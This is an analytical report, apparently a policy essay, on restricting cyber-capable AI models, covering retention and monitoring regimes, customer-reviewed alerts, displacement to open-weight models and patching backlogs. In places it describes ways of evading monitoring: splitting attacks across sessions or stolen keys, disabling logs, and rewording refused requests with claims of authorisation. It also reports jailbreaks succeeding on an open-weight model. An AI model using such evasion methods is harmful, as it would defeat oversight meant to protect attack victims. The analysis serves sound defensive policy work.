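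Stolen keys raise the same problem, and so do attacks that AI agents carry out over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

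How much a combination of requests reveals depends on whether the tasks usually occur together. Suppose each of four kinds of task appears in 10% of customers' accounts in a given month. If the tasks were unrelated, only one account in 10,000 would show all four, and a reviewer could reasonably look into it. Among approved users of a cyber model, however, the tasks are closely related, because a professional tester scans networks, tries passwords and exploits flaws every week. The combination would be weak evidence of misuse there, and the reviewer would need to know who owned the target.

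Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention. It may also keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. So it can see, for example, that one account has set off a classifier 40 times in a week. But if an attacker splits the work into pieces that never set off a classifier, the stored results will all look harmless, and nobody can search the original text later.

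### From 30-day retention to customer-held logs

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it started requiring 30 days of records on every platform that offered the models. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic was already keeping consumers' conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the new records. If automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

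Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't shown why 30 days is the right period. An attacker who did four suspicious tasks 20 days apart would never have more than two on record at once. But the attack would take two months, whereas in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude needed only a few hours to find and exploit a flaw. So even a limited window can slow an attacker down, and the defender might fix the flaw in the meantime.

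Many regulated companies understood the reasons for the rule but couldn't accept it. If Anthropic held their data, they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal organisations had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use. Willing adds that storing the data would violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is probably too strong as a general claim. The regulation allows suppliers to store personal data under suitable agreements, though those agreements take work to arrange.

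In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reported.

A week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced a different approach. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions but OpenAI's staff can't read the interactions. The records stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the records on its own machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. It was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September.

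Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company designed it with more than 100 customers and held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider globally important. Software still examines stored conversations, but the customer can now keep them in its own cloud account. Willing describes the announcement as a reversal, which is accurate about who holds the records but not about whether they should exist.

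Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until its new system was ready. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of a public beta on November 24. So for up to 12 weeks, some customers used these models with neither the 30-day records nor the new system. Anthropic had called such records essential only a few weeks before this period began.

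The exemption weakened the safeguards, although probably only to a limited extent. Anthropic's announcement temporarily exempted only the Fable models, which are more heavily filtered than Mythos, although Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic lifted the rule for Mythos too. Some of the customers may also have been large institutions with good security teams. Still, Anthropic had cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason for keeping records, and a thief can do just as much harm with a bank's key when the bank itself is honest.

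Eligible organisations can now use both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the new system, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says applying doesn't guarantee access. Customers also lose some features. For example, Anthropic won't accept new batches of requests to process later, because it would have to store them.

### Who receives an alert, and what happens next

The three arrangements differ most in who learns about suspected misuse.

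| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the software scans | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers | A rolling window of unstated length | Related interactions over an unstated period |
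| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Can the developer's staff read flagged content? | Yes, a few approved reviewers | No | Only if the customer shares it |

Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer can import into its security software. According to Pogorelec, a case doesn't include prompts or answers, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversation in their own records. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic.

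In its September announcement, Anthropic didn't say what happens if the customer ignores an alert. It wrote only that the customer's people "take it from there", and set no deadline for a reply and no penalty for not replying. Anthropic can presumably still suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy, but it would first have to learn of the breach. Its classifier results may give it some warning, but we can't tell what it can see under the new system from its account of what it keeps under older zero-retention agreements.

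OpenAI has been clearer about how it can respond to alerts. It can decide whether to act based on an alert's category and severity, and a customer that disagrees can share the conversation to explain itself. An honest customer therefore has good reason to investigate quickly. If OpenAI remains worried, it can stop offering that customer zero data retention on a model. It can then store the content itself in encrypted logs that its staff can't normally read. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead let staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

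OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before making either change. That is fair to an honest company, but it would alert a dishonest one, which could then stop or move to another developer. The notice would have the same effect if it reached an employee responsible for the misuse. OpenAI would also see only what the customer did from then on, unless the customer agreed to hand over its older records.

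Customer-held storage creates another weakness, because an administrator might stop the monitoring software from working by deleting the records or withdrawing the key needed to decrypt them. The developer can protect itself by refusing to run the model while the records are unavailable. Similarly, Anthropic's API already rejects requests for Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its requirements.

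An attack spread over several customers may also be harder to notice. If a thief had keys from four companies and used each for a quarter of the work, no company would have records of the whole attack. Neither developer said in its announcement whether its software can compare records held by different customers. But Anthropic found the distillation campaigns described earlier by noticing similar requests across thousands of accounts, and OpenAI could at least notice four alerts of the same kind on the same day.

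### Should customers review their own alerts?

The best argument for customer review is that the customer knows what normal work looks like. If an alert shows that a bank employee tried to break into a payment system at two in the morning, the bank's security team can check whether somebody had scheduled a test for that night, and can phone the employee. A reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess or ask the bank. The bank can also take away the employee's other logins, while Anthropic can only cut off access to Claude.

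Many customers also have legal reasons to keep outsiders from seeing the records. Anthropic lists privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports among the things its customers can't freely share. The customers' own staff already have the training and clearance to see them. If the alternative is storing no records at all, customer review is clearly better.

Alerting the customer to suspected misuse works well when the customer is a victim, such as a company whose key has been stolen, because it wants to stop the thief. But the person who reviews the alert may be the culprit, as was the executive who led Trenchant's leak investigation. Managers may also prefer to fire someone quietly, because if they report the misuse to the developer, the company could lose its access or alarm its clients. And if the whole company exists to run fake news sites or spy on dissidents,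 it will only learn from the alert which methods to avoid.

Even honest reviewers will have trouble with false alarms. In the earlier example, 200 approved organisations have 10,000 users in total, five of whom are misusers. Suppose that each month the software flags 80% of the misusers and 1% of the honest users (these rates are also invented). It would flag four misusers and about 100 honest people, so 96% of its alerts would be wrong.

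A developer that saw only the category and severity of these alerts couldn't safely act on that information alone. If it suspended every user the software flagged, it would suspend 25 honest users for every misuser. Waiting for a second alert would help if false alarms were random, but an honest tester's job might set off the same alarm every month. The developer therefore needs the customer's help to identify misusers, particularly with cyber models.

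At least 195 of the 200 customer organisations would employ no misuser, but each would still get a false alarm every two months on average. A reviewer who had dismissed a dozen in two years might not look closely at the next one. A small water company might have nobody to read the alarms.

Developers could fix some of this without reading anyone's conversations. They could send each alert to two people in different departments, so that a single culprit couldn't hide it. They could require customers to answer the most serious alerts within a day, and otherwise suspend the user or key involved rather than the whole company. A regulated customer could also let an independent auditor with the right clearance check a sample of its dismissed alerts. OpenAI is better placed to enforce such rules because it already learns that a serious alert exists.

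None of this would do much about a customer that is dishonest at every level, because it can answer every alert with a lie. Anthropic's 30-day rule was better in that case, since Anthropic's own reviewers could read what the software had flagged. Both new systems give up some of that protection for privacy, so a developer that adopts either one needs to be more careful about which customers it approves.

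Commercial pressure could also weaken enforcement. A developer that earns millions of dollars a year from a bank will hesitate to suspend it over an alert that is probably false. Large customers have already gotten Anthropic to change its retention policy in less than three months. That change may have been reasonable, but the same customers would also object to a suspension.

### The missing enforcement figures

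Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any of the following for its restricted programmes:

- how many alerts its monitoring produced
- what share of them were false
- how many users or organisations it suspended
- how many cases of misuse it confirmed

The lack of results is understandable for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because its public beta had been running for less than two weeks by December 5. But Trusted Access for Cyber had been running for ten months and Project Glasswing for eight. The closest thing to a result is Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models up to August. The statement covers only cyber misuse, and Anthropic didn't estimate how much its monitoring would have missed. It also doesn't cover the months after August, when Anthropic began to change the monitoring.

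The companies' larger enforcement numbers don't show how often approved customers misuse models. Anthropic's 832 classified bans came from accounts in general, and no breakdown shows how many belonged to organisations it had vetted for a restricted model. A count of suspensions among vetted customers would be useful but hard to interpret. If a developer suspended three of 200 organisations in a year, the other 197 might be honest, or the monitoring might have missed misuse by some of them.

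A planted test would give a clearer answer. With a customer's consent, the developer could ask a few of the customer's employees to imitate misuse against practice targets, without telling the people who review the alerts. If the software flagged 24 of 30 attempts, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 92%. The test would also show whether customers act on the alerts. If they acted on only 12 of the 24, the whole system would have caught 40% of the attempts, and the developer would know that better software could fix only part of the problem.

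## Where do refused users go?

A misuser who is refused access might use a rival's public model, download an open-weight one, go back to ordinary hacking tools, or give up. Criminologists have studied ordinary crime for decades and found that determined criminals often do not find another way when they are blocked. They are more likely to find one online, because switching takes minutes and the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

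### When one route to crime closes

Situational crime prevention means making a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks, brighter street lights or cameras. The usual objection is that the crime just moves, which is called displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) collected 102 evaluations of such measures that allowed them to check for this, with 574 observations in total. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure hadn't targeted, known as diffusion of benefits.

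The 26% is the share of observations consistent with displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. Two reviewers made those judgments, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which treats the figures as a general guide. It adds that where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) later pooled studies of police operations in small areas. Crime fell in those areas, and nearby areas showed no significant change, with a slight tendency to improve.

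Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that nearby crime falls because offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends and so avoid more places than anyone is watching. Offenders may also overestimate how much effort the crime now takes relative to its reward. Similarly, a fraudster whose Claude account Anthropic has banned might wonder whether OpenAI is watching too.

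Nobody appears to have tested whether AI bans have this effect, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A refused user can open another chatbot straight away, while a burglar has to find another street and learn who is at home. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves somewhere they didn't look.

### Police action against rented attacks

Booters are a closer comparison. These websites rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Their customers need little skill and can easily change supplier.

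In December 2018, the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many alternatives remained and that the fall in attack traffic was temporary. Three days after the seizure, one of the services had a new domain among the million most popular on the web. Someone had registered that domain in June and left it unused, presumably as a spare.

A larger international operation began in December 2022. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. But the returning sites lost 80 to 90% of their visitors, and global attack volume fell by 20 to 40%. The effect lasted at most about six weeks.

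A much cheaper measure worked for longer. Law enforcement spent a few thousand pounds on adverts warning people in the UK who searched for DDoS services that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended. Many of these customers were apparently casual enough for a legal warning to deter them.

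Professional criminals are more persistent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) lists three malware services that came back within six months of police disrupting them. But in the meantime, customers had to rebuild their methods around new suppliers, and some brokers became more selective about buyers.

Booters came back because their operators could rebuild them, but a hacker who loses access to Mythos can't rebuild it and has to wait for another company to make a model as good. Displacement therefore depends heavily on how long that takes.

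### How quickly substitutes caught up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a practice network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The table compares the dates for this and three other abilities.

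| Ability | First shown | Publicly sold model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a weakly defended practice network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Building complete exploits unaided | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, by June 2026, behind filters | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Taking over a practice industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | None reported | None reported |
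| Taking over a hardened network with no planted weakness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | The same models, behind safeguards | None reported |

The dates are approximate, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone publishes a test of it. "None reported" may mean only that nobody has run the test.

For the first ability, Mythos Preview's lead over a rival's public product lasted weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found OpenAI's model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was still limiting to its partners. An open-weight model took about three and a half months to catch up.

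That model was Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best public closed models did so six or seven times. It was much further behind at building exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average.

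About a month later, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access, a very short version of Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

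Anthropic has an interest in portraying a competitor's release as reckless, and independent evidence is less clear. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the closed frontier reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but been weaker at other parts of an attack.

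No open-weight model is known to match two of the four abilities, taking over the industrial control system and attacking the hardened network. A newer version of Mythos Preview took over the control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the hardened network, which is AISI's most difficult. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it could finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

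### Measuring the lag

Researchers have also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones across many tasks at once. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of an open-weight model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the average lag from the length of tasks that models can complete.

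| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release; 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release; 177 days on December 3 |
| Mozilla, average | General ability | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
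| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, but this isn't certain. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a February model on cybersecurity but only a model from the previous December in general ability. The lag seems to be shrinking. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. Distillation may explain part of the narrowing.

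Raschka's figures probably understate the gap that matters for enterprise-only access, because they compare open-weight models with closed models that anyone can buy. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 to 93 days in a month.

Because models improve so fast, a lag of a few months makes a large difference in capability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 40% as long as those the leading model can. It might be able to steal a password but not use it to reach a bank's payment system.

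Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag on purpose, and one has tried. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
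|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill presumably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone who found the released model too weak could download DeepSeek's instead, which did better on the same test. Someone intent on misuse might also be able to train the missing knowledge back in. AISI found that this kind of filtering worked in open-weight protein models but might not survive further training.

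### Why test scores mislead

Testers usually want to know the most a model can do, so they ask developers to switch off the safeguards. AISI did this when it tested models on the hardened network, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the models the public gets. A refused user who buys GPT-6 Astra gets a model that could take over the network but will often decline to help.

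Even an unreliable filter can stop a long attack. If each of 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of triggering a block that ends the attempt, only 19% of attempts will reach the end. But a block ends the attempt only if the developer suspends the account or the user can't find a way around the block. Uren describes a not especially skilled hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests. The hacker reworded each one, stressed that the work was authorised, and continued.

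Safeguards on the leading public models have become stricter since then, although Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's in June. Fasano and colleagues found that simple ways of getting round the safeguards on GLM-5.3 worked 64 to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a patient attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, a filtered public model is clearly a worse substitute than one would expect from its score.

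An open-weight model may be a better option for refused users, because they can train away the refusals and work unobserved. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this privacy could transform cybercrime because criminals could use the model at every stage of their work. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them, which a criminal who depends on one model would have good reason to do.

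Low prices also help attackers. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could afford nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Attempts on a real company wouldn't be independent, though, because a competent security team would react to the first few. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

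Running the best open-weight models privately is also harder than downloading them. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 19 H100 chips. Most petty criminals would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could refuse them or monitor what they did.

Hosting companies don't seem to be doing much to block misuse. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on all six recent releases they tested, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But getting to that point cost the researchers over $100,000, and they spent about as much again on Chrome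 without success. Most people who would misuse a chatbot couldn't afford those sums, though a ransomware gang could.

### Is a delay worth having?

Uren considers it "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors. Uren argues that straightforward hacking no longer needs a frontier model, so governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. The claim about hacking is well supported, as the Ethiopian case involved models from late 2025 and open-weight models have since caught up with them. But desktop models at Mythos's level are some way off, given the memory that the largest models need, and a restriction can be useful even if it is temporary.

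In the earlier example, restriction prevented about $40 million of harm. If we treat that as a year's harm, and an equally good substitute appears after five months, restriction still prevents about $17 million.

Developers also keep releasing better models. Anthropic has replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so a refused user who finds a model as good as an earlier version is still behind the latest. If attackers always lag in this way, how much the lag limits them depends on whether potential victims use the time to fix their software. An attacker with last spring's best model can do little to a company that has fixed every flaw the model can find, but can do as much damage as ever to a company that hasn't updated anything.

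In early October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued against restriction by suggesting that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it.

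October's disclosures don't settle the matter, because people often report flaws so that others can fix them, and a rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are working harder. The quiet September is also weak evidence for Lambert's claim. When GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for nearly five months. If GLM-5.3's release did little damage, one possible reason is that the delay had given defenders enough time to fix flaws. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers and defenders would have gotten it on the same day.

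A month was also a short period to judge from, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and victims often take months to discover a break-in.

### Switching, giving up and never needing the model

Many of the misusers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports had no need for a restricted model. Dozens of public models can write the fluent messages a dating-app fraudster needs, or the many passable articles a fake-news producer needs. Public models are also enough for the Ethiopian hacker, at least against the kinds of company this person was already breaking into. Restricting Mythos has no effect on these people.

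Professionals with a definite goal and the skill to compare tools are the most likely to switch to another model. Zhipu switched when Fable's protections got in the way of its distillation. A ransomware gang would probably switch too, and would lose some time and some of its harder targets. State teams can use open-weight models for routine work while they look for a stolen key or a willing insider to get them access to a restricted model for the rest.

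People who wanted the restricted model for its own sake might give up. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview was looking for unreleased models, so an older public one would hardly have satisfied it. Casual offenders may also stop. Some booter customers did when they saw an advert about the law, and a refusal from Anthropic might similarly deter someone who was only half serious.

The earlier formula assumes that everyone who is refused switches to a substitute, so it understates the effect of the restriction if some people give up instead. Suppose a misuser would succeed 5% of the time with the restricted model and 4% with the substitute. Refusing someone who switches lowers their chance of success by one percentage point, but refusing someone who gives up lowers it by all five. If one in five gives up, the average reduction is 1.8 points, compared with one point if everyone switches.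 These numbers are invented, and the average somewhat overstates the benefit, since the people who give up are probably those who were least likely to succeed.

Anthropic and OpenAI could find out part of the answer, because both hold identity documents from applicants they have refused. By comparing these documents in encrypted form, they could count how many people refused by one company had then applied to the other, without revealing the names of the rest. The count would miss anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 instead.

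## What do defenders gain from early access, and who is left out?

A delay of a few months is most useful if defenders spend it repairing their software. If a company uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw in May, an attacker who finds the same flaw in September can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix, even with a stolen key to the same model. Restriction can therefore reduce harm even if the model eventually leaks. Anthropic gave this time for repairs as the purpose of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for using a limited "defender's window".

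Approved organisations have found tens of thousands of flaws. Repairs have been much slower, at least where outsiders can count them, and many of the people who have to make them didn't have access to the model at first.

### How much a repair is worth

The earlier formula for harm avoided left out repairs, which lower an attacker's chance of success both with the restricted model (s) and with a substitute (t). How much repairs help depends on how many flaws remain, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a network has ten flaws that would each let an attacker in, and the attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each.

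| Flaws fixed | Attacker's chance of finding a way in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | 0% |

Fixing half the flaws cuts the attacker's chances by only a quarter. The first fix lowers them by less than three percentage points and the last by 20, so defenders gain most when they can fix every flaw. In the earlier worked example, restricted release still left $60 million of added harm, and cutting that by a quarter would prevent another $15 million.

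### What partners found in their own software

Anthropic says that by May 22, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

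By October the reported total was far larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since the partners who answered could be the ones that used the model most.

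Outsiders can't count how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the repairs appearing in Anthropic's public figures. The best independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which counted serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations. June's count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. Companies usually publish a flaw when they release its fix, so repairs probably rose sharply as well. Epoch warns that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase.

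Governments have also found flaws this way. On June 23, a US official said an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). By then, a US government directive had kept Mythos 5 offline for 11 days. The finding suggests that even closely guarded systems can benefit from early testing. But an attacker would usually need access to a classified network to exploit such a flaw, and the government gains little until it fixes the flaws.

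OpenAI's largest repair figures come from Codex Security, a code-scanning product. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that by June the product had scanned more than 30,000 codebases and people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. OpenAI's software counted over 500,000 more as fixed automatically. The count made by people is more trustworthy, but neither count measures the benefit of restricted access, because Codex Security also runs on general models.

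In the clearest case of a repair blocking other people's attacks, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox during safety tests. Mozilla fixed it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks on popular software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the fix led five of the six Firefox entrants to withdraw, and that nobody at the contest broke into the browser. Several teams had apparently been relying on the same flaw.

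### The open-source backlog

Repairs are easier to follow in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans it with Mythos and other Claude models and privately reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic publishes a running count, which stood as follows on November 2:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
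| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

The rows aren't a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Still, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, leaving 4,458 open or unresolved. Roughly half the reports were probably less than three months old, so some fixes may still be coming.

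VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since September. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. According to KIberblick, Anthropic's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed but the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. Anthropic's figure is probably the better estimate. It was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws over the next two months.

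Even at about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need three and a half years to clear the backlog if every report were real and no new ones arrived.

Anthropic says independent human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. In October it began offering maintainers a scanner that lets them skip this review and check the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Many duplicated other Anthropic reports. The company removed these duplicates from its November totals, according to its *About this dashboard*.

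Skipping the review moves the work to people who have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine still needed an assessment. Many researchers have searched curl for flaws, so other projects may get more useful reports. But Claude generally rates flaws as more severe than they are. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way.

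Repair therefore looks like the slowest step measured in open source. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can't include flaws that were still unfixed. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

Finding more flaws does little good if nobody has time to act on them, but better reports seem to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search, and it checks each flaw and prepares a reproducible demonstration before contacting the maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. However, KIberblick has an interest in making its method look good, and nobody has shown that the method would work for 38,000 candidates.

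Holding flaws back is also risky, because other people may find them. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could have found those flaws before the maintainers did.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, since attackers never use most published flaws. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

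### One flaw from discovery to installation

The following invented timeline concerns a serious flaw in an open-source remote-access program that 1,000 hospitals use. Half of the hospitals install the fix within 90 days, in line with a finding by Moody's, the credit-rating company, that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The magazine that published Poireault's article reported that finding in October.

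| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An approved company finds the flaw with a restricted model |
| 30 | A security firm confirms it and tells the maintainers |
| 60 | The maintainers release a fix |
| 90 | The company publishes the technical details |
| 150 | Half the hospitals have the fix, and an open-weight model can now find the flaw |

On day 150, an attacker with the open-weight model can use the flaw against 500 hospitals. If the developer had sold the restricted model to everyone on day 0, all 1,000 hospitals would have been exposed immediately, so the head start protected half of them.

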